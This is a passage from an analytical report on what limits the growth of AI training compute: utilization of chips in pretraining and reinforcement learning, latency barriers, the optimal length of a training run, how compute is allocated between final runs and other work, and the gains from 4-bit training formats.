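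Part of that drop comes from how Reflection counts operations. Its formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves out most of the work of attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted work was only about 2 percent of the total in pretraining, but it grows with the length of the text. In about one in six of Beam's layers, attention covers the whole text. If a single document filled all 512,000 tokens, attention in those layers would add about 170 billion operations per token to the 140 billion counted, and the true MFU would be about 17 percent. Since many documents are presumably shorter, the real figure is probably between 7.7 and 17 percent.

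### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The chips spend most of this stage generating attempts, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused.

A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory again for each token. Thousands of tokens can share each read in pretraining, but during generation a token can share a read only with tokens from other texts being generated at the same time. An H100 working in 8-bit format needs about 300 tokens per read to keep its arithmetic units busy.

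The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that generating text with a large sparse model leaves most of a chip's compute idle. Beam had about 110,000 attempts in progress at once on up to 8,576 generating chips, or about 13 per chip. Chips can pool their texts, but a sparse model then spreads the tokens over many experts.

At most 1,920 chips did the actual training, and they could also be delayed, because they couldn't start on a batch until enough attempts had finished. Some attempts take far longer than others, especially if the model has to wait for a program to run. If Reflection started more attempts at once to keep the training chips supplied, they were more likely to come from an outdated version of the model.

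Few measurements of utilization in reinforcement learning exist, so analysts have to assume a value. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20 percent, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The geometric means of these two ranges are 10 percent and about 3 percent, respectively. The calculations below use the main text's range unless otherwise noted.

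If reinforcement learning takes a share $s$ of the chip-hours, average utilization is

$$(1-s)\,u_{\text{pre}} + s\,u_{\text{RL}}.$$

If utilization is 23 percent in pretraining (the geometric mean of 15 and 35) and 10 percent in reinforcement learning, raising reinforcement learning's share $s$ from a tenth to a half lowers average utilization from about 22 to 16 percent. A developer could therefore improve both stages a little and still see its overall utilization fall as $s$ rises.

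Beam is already past that point. Its main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or some 7.1 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining, so reinforcement learning took more than two thirds of the combined total. Pretraining ran at 18 percent utilization. If reinforcement learning ran at 10 percent, the average across both would be between 12 and 13 percent, ignoring downtime. With the appendix's range, the average would be about 8 percent.

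Better generation methods could recover some of this. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, which uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Reflection reports that speculative decoding makes Beam generate text 1.9 to 3 times as fast.

### Limits for very large runs

Most of the losses so far are engineering problems. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked whether utilization must eventually fall no matter how good the engineering is. They built a model of distributed training that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among a given number of chips. For a three-month run on H100s, they found that utilization starts to fall noticeably at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. They also found a hard barrier at about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, beyond which adding chips doesn't help at all.

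The barrier comes from the delay each time chips communicate. A training run consists of many updates to the model, and each update has to wait for the one before. Epoch AI gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a model has $N$ parameters and trains on $20N$ tokens, a common rule for making the best use of compute. If it processes $B$ tokens per update (the batch size), it needs $20N/B$ updates. Each update passes forward and backward through $n$ layers with two matrix multiplications per layer, so it includes at least $4n$ delays of length $\tau$. All of this has to fit into the run length $T$:

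$$4n\tau \cdot \frac{20N}{B} \le T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{TB}{80\,n\,\tau}.$$

With a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a run of three months, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Under this rule, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count $N$, so the barrier is at about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

The lower limit, where utilization starts to fall, comes from bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can move per second. As a run spreads over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it has to exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for this limit also depends on the square of run length times batch size. Both limits therefore move by the same factor if the hardware, the number of layers and everything else stay the same:

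| Run | Utilization starts to fall | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP | $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP |
| 3 months, batch twice as large | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | $8 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 6 months | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | $8 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 9 months | $1.8 \times 10^{29}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{32}$ |

The last three rows come from the square law, not the full simulation, and are no more precise than the first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, because small changes in the inputs have large effects.

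A limit on run length therefore also limits how many chips a developer can use efficiently. Grok 4 was trained with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is a factor of 40 below the first limit for a three-month run and a factor of 360 below it for a nine-month run. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it would reach these levels about 2.7 and 4.2 years after Grok 4.

Batch size is harder to predict than run length. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size, making the batch larger barely increases how much the model learns per update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the largest useful batch grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. When Epoch AI instead used a faster rate found by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, the training compute at which utilization falls rose from $2 \times 10^{28}$ to about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. A still faster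 rate, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, raises it to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. A developer could also build models with fewer, wider layers, but little published research examines how much that would hurt performance.

The lower limit marks the point at which a run falls below 80 percent of the utilization a single chip can sustain. Past that point, when bandwidth is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to decline gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then still do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much useful work, so a developer can keep scaling up training but pays more for each operation.

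The assumed hardware is also out of date. The simulated H100s sit in groups of eight, with fast links inside each group and slower ones between groups. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gave the groups the much faster links of an NVIDIA SuperPOD cluster, delays replaced bandwidth as the main constraint, and the limit rose to about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. Beam's racks have fast links among 72 chips, so the limit of $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP is probably too low for current clusters. But faster chips lower the limit because they need more data per second, which is why the H100 had a lower limit than the older A100 in the original simulations. The simulations also leave out failures and uneven load, so real runs would do worse.

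Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. This expense may well stop training runs from growing before the barrier does.

### The case for improvement

Low utilization leaves room to improve. In steady pretraining, Beam's chips each delivered about 470 TFLOP/s. In the *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* benchmark, the same type of chip reached 1,233 TFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3, 2.6 times as much. The comparison favors the benchmark because its experts were evenly loaded and perhaps also because it used lower-precision arithmetic. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a sparse model can do considerably better than Beam's 21 percent of the BF16 peak.

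Epoch AI estimates that utilization has risen by 1.1x a year, but the 90 percent confidence interval, 1.0 to 1.2, includes no growth. Even at 1.1x a year, utilization would take more than seven years to double, and its rise would account for only about 7 percent of the growth in training compute. The estimate is based on just 22 models, so a few unusual runs could change it.

A higher MFU is also not always worth having. Developers could raise it by training dense models on short texts and doing little reinforcement learning. They have instead moved toward sparse models, long texts and more reinforcement learning, presumably because these produce better systems for the same money. If that continues, average MFU may stay about where it is even as engineers keep fixing individual sources of inefficiency.

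## The case that run length has no firm limit

If utilization stays about where it is, further growth depends more on run length, and critics doubt that run length has a ceiling near nine months. The fullest criticism is *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a spring 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, with advice from Epoch researchers. The critics object that chips keep their value after a run, that hardware improves in steps, and that developers can add chips and change methods during a run.

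### Chips outlast the run

In Sevilla and colleagues' model, the cost of a training run includes the full price of its chips, as though they were worthless afterwards. But the developer can use them for the next AI model or rent them out.

Chip designs stay in use for frontier training for several years. Epoch AI looked at 149 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. For each chip design, it measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last of these models trained on it. Five designs at least as new as NVIDIA's V100 had dropped out of frontier training, and their median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for seven older designs was 2.6 years. These figures are slightly high because developers often announce a model weeks or months after training ends.

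Developers keep buying a chip design after its release, so a single chip may spend less time in training than the design does. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimate that a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more. People agree less about what the chip is worth by then. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, notes that the three largest cloud companies depreciate servers over six years, and expects this to shorten to five. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) says the real lifespan is probably much shorter than companies assume in their accounts. NVIDIA responds that buyers use older chips to run models rather than train them.

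On any of these estimates, a nine-month run uses up only part of a chip's life, so the model overstates what the run costs. But correcting this doesn't favor long runs, because if a developer pays only for the time it uses, a short run on many chips costs no more than a long run on a few and can start later with better chips. At the extreme, this reasoning implies that the developer should rent an enormous number of chips at the last moment, which the critics themselves call practically impossible.

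A large developer is more likely to have a fixed number of chips in the short term. Training for longer is then attractive because, as Epoch AI notes, it adds compute without requiring more chips or power. Waiting also brings no better hardware, so price-performance drops out of the formula and only algorithmic progress remains. Epoch's rate for that is 3x a year, which I calculate would make the best length $1/\ln 3$ years, or 10.9 months instead of 8.6. Even if the objection about hardware is accepted in full, it adds only a little over two months.

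### Chips improve in steps

The model also assumes that chips get a little better every day, but new designs arrive every one to two years. Most past runs were short enough to finish before the next design came out, so a developer that postponed such a run by a few weeks would usually have trained on the same chip.

Suppose that a new generation of chips arrives every two years and that price-performance grows by 1.35x a year on average, so that each generation is 1.82 times as good as the last. With a fixed budget and deadline, waiting for the new chip helps only if it arrives within the first 45 percent of the planned run ($1 - 1/1.82 = 0.45$), which is about the first six weeks of a three-month run. If runs start at random times, waiting would help in about 6 percent of three-month runs and 17 percent of nine-month runs.

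The objection is therefore strong for the short runs of the past and weaker for runs near the proposed limit. Even near that limit, five out of six developers would have no reason to wait for hardware.

### The 2023 test

The critics also checked the model against past runs. They started with 746 and ended up with 95, mostly because the others had no recorded length. They then compared the longest run with four versions of the limit, using Epoch's estimates at the time:

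| What improves while the developer waits | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Chips | 42.6 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 9.96 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9.12 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 5.4 months |

The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months, so it broke only the shortest bound.

That run was almost certainly OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. The critics date their longest run to 2019, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports exactly 180 days of training, or 4,320 hours. But those days were spread over almost ten months, from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, because OpenAI repeatedly restarted the run or returned to an earlier version. Epoch AI lists the same run at 296 days. In calendar time, OpenAI Five took 9.7 months, which also exceeds the 9.12-month bound and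 is about a week short of the 9.96-month one.

The model predicts only that later runs will outperform long ones, so one long run doesn't refute it. The critics' more interesting evidence concerns how developers choose their hardware. The average run used a chip that had been on the market for 2.54 years and offered about half the price-performance of the best one available. Chips were about as old in runs longer than 100 hours (2.53 years on average) and older in runs of more than $10^{20}$ FLOP (3 years).

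Using old chips doesn't undermine the model as long as waiting still gets a developer a better chip. If every developer used chips that were two and a half years old, price-performance would be lower by a constant factor but would grow at the same rate, so the best run length would stay the same.

If longer runs have to start earlier on worse hardware, then among runs from the same year, the longer ones should have lower price-performance. The critics found this pattern in no year except 2016, for which there were only four runs. This is good evidence against the model as a description of ordinary training runs. It is much weaker evidence about runs of nine months, because the dataset contains hardly any runs that long, and hardware barely changes during a run of a few days or weeks.

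The critics also found that longer runs yielded far more compute per dollar, with an $R^2$ of about 0.85 among the longer runs. They concluded that developers could have done better by training for longer. However, the correlation largely follows from how compute per dollar was calculated. It is price-performance multiplied by run length and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, and run lengths differed by several orders of magnitude. The calculation also includes the full price of the chips, even for a short run. The critics concede that the correlation isn't surprising. Developers may well stop short of the length that would maximize compute per dollar, but that is consistent with an upper bound on run length.

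Finally, the critics asked developers directly. Many didn't reply, and many who did said they couldn't discuss it. People on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict for anyone to plan run lengths around it. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. That claim is secondhand, but if true, at least one frontier developer has moved a run to new chips.

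After about 50 hours of work, the critics were more than 95 percent confident that the model didn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85 percent confident that it wouldn't in future. They still estimated a weak upper bound on run length of about six months until 2030, based on the longest run in their data and the trend in each year's longest run. That bound is shorter than Epoch's limit, but it reflects what developers have done and gives no reason why they couldn't train for longer.

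### Whether the limit holds if nobody calculates it

In a reply under *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, Epoch AI largely agrees with the point about motives. It says developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. But it defends the original argument as an upper bound, and expects a limit of roughly a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

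Sevilla and colleagues argue that developers whose runs happen to be near the best length outperform other developers. If so, the limit could hold even if no one calculates it.

This argument requires a real penalty for missing the best length, and the penalty is small over a wide range. The fraction of the maximum that a run yields in the fixed-budget model, $gLe^{1-gL}$, depends only on the ratio of its length $L$ to the best length, so some results hold at any rate of progress:

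- A run half as long as the best yields 82 percent of the maximum.
- A run twice as long yields 74 percent.
- Any run between 0.61 and 1.53 times the best length yields at least 90 percent.

At the 2025 rates, the last range is about 5 to 13 months. These figures are calculated from the formula, and neither Epoch nor its critics published them.

A developer that trains for twice the best length could make up the loss by spending 36 percent more. At Epoch's growth rate of 2.4x a year, spending rises that much in about four months. A developer with a badly chosen run length could therefore easily beat a poorer one that trained for the best length. Competition would probably eliminate three-year runs, but it is too weak to keep developers from training for 12 months instead of nine.

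Past runs may also not have been near the best length. In a comment on the post by Sevilla and colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu, one of its authors, wrote that actual run lengths were not far from what the analysis suggested might be optimal. But until June 2023 the shortest estimate in that analysis was about 2.5 months, because it used a mistaken figure for budget growth. Large language models published in 2022 often took one to four months to train. Google's PaLM took 64 days and the open model BLOOM 117, according to Epoch AI. Those lengths are close to the mistaken estimate and well below the corrected one of 6.5 months.

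### Changing methods during a run

Algorithmic progress is the main reason to keep runs short, so the critics' case depends mainly on whether developers can adopt better methods without starting again. Commenters on the post by Sevilla and colleagues argued that they can, by resuming a run from a checkpoint with a better learning method. One commenter thought that a run under way could benefit from upgrades nearly as much as a new one, except for major changes to the architecture or the training data.

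OpenAI Five is the best-documented example. OpenAI kept changing the model's design and training process, and the game's publisher kept changing the game. The developers used a set of tools they called surgery to convert the old model into one with a different shape that played equally well, so they didn't have to start again each time. In the simplest case, they enlarged the network without changing its outputs and then continued training. Berner and colleagues report more than twenty surgeries in ten months, or about one every two weeks. The last change of game version came eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, far too late to train a new model.

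The hardware changed too. The number of machines varied by a factor of about three over the run.

But carrying the old model along took much more training than starting over with the final design. OpenAI later did start over, and this "Rerun" needed only 20 percent of the training to reach a 98 percent win rate against the original, as another commenter on the post by Sevilla and colleagues pointed out. A rival that started late with the final design would have won easily, as the nine-month argument implies. However, the rival could have had that design only if OpenAI had shared it, because the developers learned what worked during the long run. The fivefold difference also includes the training needed to adapt to new versions of the game, which a language model doesn't need.

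The same commenter gave reasons to expect problems when moving any model to new hardware. A new chip usually has a different balance of memory, communication speed and number formats, which changes the best shape for the model. A model designed for the old chips will run less efficiently on the new ones, and some changes of number format may make its training unstable. The severity of these problems depends on what kind of progress occurs. If improvements come mostly from data while chips stay much the same, a developer might upgrade one model indefinitely. A radically different number format could force the developer to discard the old model.

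The formula for the best run length can be extended to cover partial upgrades. Let $\varphi$ be the share of algorithmic progress that a developer can apply to a run already under way, and suppose that an upgrade makes later training more efficient but doesn't improve the training already done. The best length is then

$$L = \frac{1}{\varphi g_S}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\varphi g_S}{g_H+(1-\varphi)g_S}\right).$$

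As $\varphi$ approaches zero, this becomes the familiar $1/(g_H+g_S)$. For a developer that can't get better chips by waiting, $g_H$ is zero. At the 2025 rates, the extended formula gives:

| Share of algorithmic progress usable mid-run | Waiting brings better chips | Waiting brings no better chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months | 10.9 months |
| Half | 10.9 months | 15.1 months |
| Three quarters | 13.0 months | 20.2 months |
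| All | 16.8 months | no limit |

The limit disappears only when the developer can use every improvement immediately and has nothing to gain from newer chips. In other cases, the limit shifts by months. Even a developer that can use all algorithmic progress should train for no more than 17 months if waiting would give it better chips, because the early months of a long run use poor methods and contribute little.

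Nobody has a good estimate of $\varphi$ for language models. One half is a reasonable guess, since developers can change the data and learning settings partway through a run but have more trouble changing the architecture. That would put the limit between 11 and 15 months, though somewhat shorter or longer runs would be nearly as good.

### Training compute and effective compute

The nine-month limit applies to a developer that wants to maximize effective compute. A developer that cared only about training compute would ignore algorithmic progress and train for about 40 months, the limit when only chips improve.

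Over a wide range of lengths, therefore, a longer run uses more training compute and produces a worse result. The table compares runs with the same budget and finishing date, at the 2025 rates and with no upgrades to the method:

| Run length | Training compute, relative to 8.6 months | Effective compute, relative to 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 months | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 months | 1.28 | 0.94 |
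| 18 months | 1.66 | 0.70 |
| 24 months | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 40 months | 2.12 | 0.12 |

A year-long run would do 28 percent more arithmetic than an 8.6-month run but have 6 percent less effective compute. It would still look like progress on a chart of training compute. A 40-month run would perform even more FLOP, but it would be far out of date.

No physical obstacle prevents training runs longer than nine months, but developers would gain nothing from them while algorithms improve this fast. If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.5x a year, the nine-month limit would rise to 17 months, and if progress stopped, it would rise to 40. Either change would leave more room for training compute to grow through longer runs.

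### One base model, several releases

All of these limits assume that a run has a clear beginning and end, which is not the case for models built in stages. Reflection's Beam had 21.9 days of pretraining, then midtraining, and then a main reinforcement learning run of about four weeks. Its run length is about three weeks if only pretraining counts, but at least seven weeks if all the stages count, even excluding any gaps between them.

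The ambiguity grows if a developer releases one model and then continues training from the same base model to produce the next. The second release could count as a short new run or as the latest part of a long one. Epoch AI excludes models fine-tuned from a base model from its trend in run lengths, so such a release would not raise the trend, however much further training it received. Its training compute would still include all the operations used to train the base model.

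In 2022, one commenter on the post by Sevilla and colleagues expected that developers racing each other would have strong incentives to reuse trained models, by adding layers or expanding them in other ways. This would remove one of the main drawbacks of a long run, because a developer could release improved versions along the way instead of leaving the market to its competitors while it trains.

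The base would still age. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a developer could match a year-old base with a third of the original compute. If chip price-performance also improves 1.35x a year, replacing the base would cost about 25 percent of the original price after one year and about 6 percent after two. These figures use Epoch's rates and ignore any later upgrades to the base. Eventually, a new base becomes cheaper than another round of work on the old one.

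The commenter who described the downsides of carrying a model over also expected each replacement to be a jump. A developer that starts again because of a new chip can also adopt all the software improvements made since the last base. If progress in chips or software stalls, developers will keep the old base longer, then make a bigger jump.

When applying the limit, run length should probably be measured from the start of the base model's training, since the developer commits to an architecture and most of the training data at that point. A base model that a developer kept improving for two years would then count as a two-year run. But chips might have been training it for only a fraction of that time, as with OpenAI Five, which trained for 180 days out of 296, so its training compute could be much smaller than the run length suggests.

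## The case for other sources of compute: allocation and number formats

Limits on run length and utilization would matter less if a developer could get more training compute from the chips it already has, either by using more of them for the final training run or by training in a number format with fewer bits.

Epoch AI thinks training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers devote a larger fraction of their computing stock to training, though it expects the total stock to grow more slowly as data centers and chip factories take longer to build. OpenAI's stock was growing by about 2.2x a year in dollar terms. If each dollar also bought 1.35 times as much performance every year, the stock's FLOP/s would roughly triple annually. To sustain fivefold growth in training compute, the final training run's share of the stock would have to rise 1.7-fold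 in one year and 2.8-fold in two.

### How much compute goes to final runs

Denain and Wu estimated this share for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
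| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the developers never released.

For the two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu divided each released model's training compute by the useful throughput of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Because developers pay for compute months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each spending period to models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying utilization, price and any unknown training compute.

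The results are very uncertain. If true utilization is half the assumed value, the final runs cost twice as much and their share doubles. A single video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost MiniMax from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. Z.ai's reported spending covers only the compute it rented, so its share is probably somewhat overstated.

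OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion. Four years would put it at $4 billion and lower the final runs' share of the total from 9.6 to about 7 percent.

These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. But spending better indicates how many chips a developer could move to final runs, because it roughly tracks chip-hours.

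The shares also cover every model released in the period, so the share of any one run is smaller. GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's largest run in that period. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges give 63,000 chips for 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $390 million. That is 8 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or 6 percent of its total compute spending, which includes $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users). If the chip count, duration and price are independent, the cost has an 80 percent range of about $200 million to $750 million.

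OpenAI then appears to have reduced the share of R&D compute it used for final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5's final run cost no more than $390 million, it took at most a little over 4 percent of R&D compute. OpenAI evidently had enough chips for a larger run, but Epoch thinks it got better returns from additional post-training (the stages after pretraining) on a smaller model. Epoch also thinks that more post-training would have required experiments for which OpenAI lacked the compute or the time.

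### One pool of chip-hours

A run's allocation share is the fraction of the developer's chips it occupies, multiplied by the fraction of the year it lasts. A run that occupies 40 percent of the chips for three months uses 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percent, of the year's chip-hours.

| Fraction of the fleet | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
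| 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

With a fixed fleet, a run that uses 10 percent of the year's chip-hours can grow at most tenfold through a longer duration and a larger fraction of the fleet combined. If the original run lasts three months, a nine-month run on the whole fleet uses 75 percent of the year's chip-hours, or 7.5 times as much. Multiplying the threefold gain in duration by the tenfold gain from raising the share to 100 percent gives thirtyfold, but that counts the same chip-hours twice.

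At about $2.12 per chip-hour, OpenAI's $6.8 billion would have paid for an average of about 366,000 H100s throughout 2024. GPT-4.5 would then have used about 17 percent of that fleet for a third of the year. A run on half the fleet for nine months would have used 6.5 times as many chip-hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's fleet included other chips and presumably grew during the year.

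Developers can move chips into a run that has already started. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection changed the number of training chips several times without losing the model's state, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The ratio of chips generating text to chips doing the training varied from 3.9 to 5.4. Moving chips is harder if they are in distant data centers or are too old to work efficiently with the rest.

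### What a larger share costs

Raising a run's share of chip-hours from 10 to 20 percent takes a ninth of the chip-hours that everything else was using. Raising it from 10 to 40 percent takes a third, and raising it from 10 to 75 percent takes almost three quarters. The first doubling therefore displaces little other work, but further increases soon displace much of it.

Most of the compute would have to come from experiments rather than inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Moving all inference compute to R&D would have increased its R&D compute by two thirds, but cost it $4.5 billion in revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai had even less to gain, because they spent only 27 percent and 5 percent as much on inference as on R&D compute.

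Epoch AI warns that running fewer or smaller experiments makes better training methods harder to discover. Suppose a developer quadruples its final run's share of compute, from 10 to 40 percent, and that losing a third of its other compute slows its algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 2.5x. The slower progress would cancel out the gain in effective compute after 7.6 years, or after only 3.4 years if progress slowed to 2x a year. Slower progress eventually outweighs the one-time gain from a larger share because its effect compounds. These rates are illustrative, since the effect of experiments on progress is hard to measure.

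A developer behind the frontier might lose less by shifting compute from experiments to final runs, because it can copy methods that others have already tested. Denain and Wu expected such developers to use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

Quadrupling the share of a developer's chip-hours that goes to a training run would supply one year of training compute growth at the historical rate of about fourfold a year. But once a run uses 40 percent of the year's chip-hours, its share can rise only another 2.5-fold, and a developer that wants to keep serving customers and doing research has to stop well before that.

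### How fewer bits make chips faster

Narrower number formats give the final run more compute without taking chips from anything else. Schultheis and Alistarh explain in *LLMQ* (2025) that numbers with fewer bits require less data movement and fewer transistors for each operation. On NVIDIA's GB200, moving from 16 bits to 8 doubles peak throughput, and moving to 4 bits doubles it again. On the GB300, peak throughput for 4-bit arithmetic is six times that for BF16, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

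The usual 4-bit format has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Small blocks of numbers share a scale factor so that the format can cover the range of values in a model. MXFP4 has one power-of-two scale factor for every 32 numbers. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has a more precise 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, plus one factor for the whole matrix. Including the block factors, each NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits.

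The gain from lower-precision number formats is limited. NVIDIA lists no format below 4 bits for its Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300), and the chips' 6-bit formats are no faster than their 8-bit ones. Even if one-bit arithmetic worked for training, moving to it from 4 bits would halve the bit width only twice.

### How much faster training gets

Lower-precision number formats speed up actual training much less than their peak figures suggest. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) tested 8-bit training on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. For 4-bit training, *Quartet II* (2026) measured models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters on eight B200 chips, and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) gives a figure for a 4-billion-parameter model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compared NVIDIA's software with custom code on an 8-billion-parameter model.

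| Test | Format | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| *FP8-Flow-MoE* | 8-bit | 1.06–1.16x |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | 4-bit | about 1.2x |
| *Quartet II* | 4-bit | 1.48–1.68x |
| *Format-Aware Fusion*, NVIDIA's software | 4-bit | 1.47x |
| *Format-Aware Fusion*, fastest custom code | 4-bit | 2.02x |

The main reason is that only some of the work gets faster. If a share $p$ of the original training time goes to operations that become $s$ times as fast, the whole step becomes

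$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast. The best result in *Quartet II*, 1.68x, would follow if 54 percent of the time went to operations that became four times as fast. Even if those operations then took no time at all, training would be only 2.2 times as fast as in BF16. Converting numbers to the 4-bit format also takes time, and much of the custom code's advantage comes from doing this more efficiently.

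Small tests probably overstate how much 4-bit training would speed up large clusters, where chips also spend time communicating. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) found 4-bit training to be 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as 8-bit training on workstation chips, but it measured only the forward and backward passes and left out communication and other overheads.

### What has to stay in higher precision

Every large 4-bit run so far has kept part of the model in a higher-precision format. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Training became unstable when every linear layer (the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation) used 4 bits, so NVIDIA kept 16 percent of those layers in BF16. It also kept the embeddings, attention calculations and output layer in higher precision, and the master copy of the weights in 32 bits.

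These exceptions reduce the possible speedup. If 15 percent of the matrix arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the arithmetic as a whole runs only 2.8 times as fast, before any other losses.

The 12-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as an 8-bit version trained in the same way. Its loss, the prediction error that training reduces, was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and a little over 1.5 percent higher at the end. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for the 8-bit model. It did slightly worse on coding.

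NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a sparse model that uses 12 billion parameters per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA kept the last 15 percent of the network in BF16 for stability. It also kept the attention layers' matrices in BF16 because the model has few attention layers. One type of layer used 8 bits because too many of its values rounded to zero in 4 bits. Rounding to zero also affected other parts of the model, and by the end of pretraining, 7 percent of the parameters had a gradient (the signal for how to adjust them) of exactly zero.

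The largest of these models, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), uses 55 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens. To measure how 4-bit arithmetic affected the loss, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in its training and continued the copies in BF16. The average gap in loss between these copies and the 4-bit model was below 0.4 percent. However, each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, so this isn't a comparison with a full BF16 run.

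At six operations per parameter per token, that model took about $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, twice Beam's pretraining but little more than 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents evidence that gaps shrink as models get larger, which gives some reason to expect that 4-bit training would also work for a frontier run. But problems can appear late. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when all its layers used 4 bits, even with their best method. The ranking of methods settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so short tests are a poor guide.

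A developer can also finish a run in higher precision to reduce the loss gap. The training schedule in *Dory1.0-4B* covers 6 trillion tokens, with about 4.5 trillion in NVFP4 and the rest in BF16. A 20 percent speedup on the NVFP4 portion alone makes the whole schedule about 14 percent faster.

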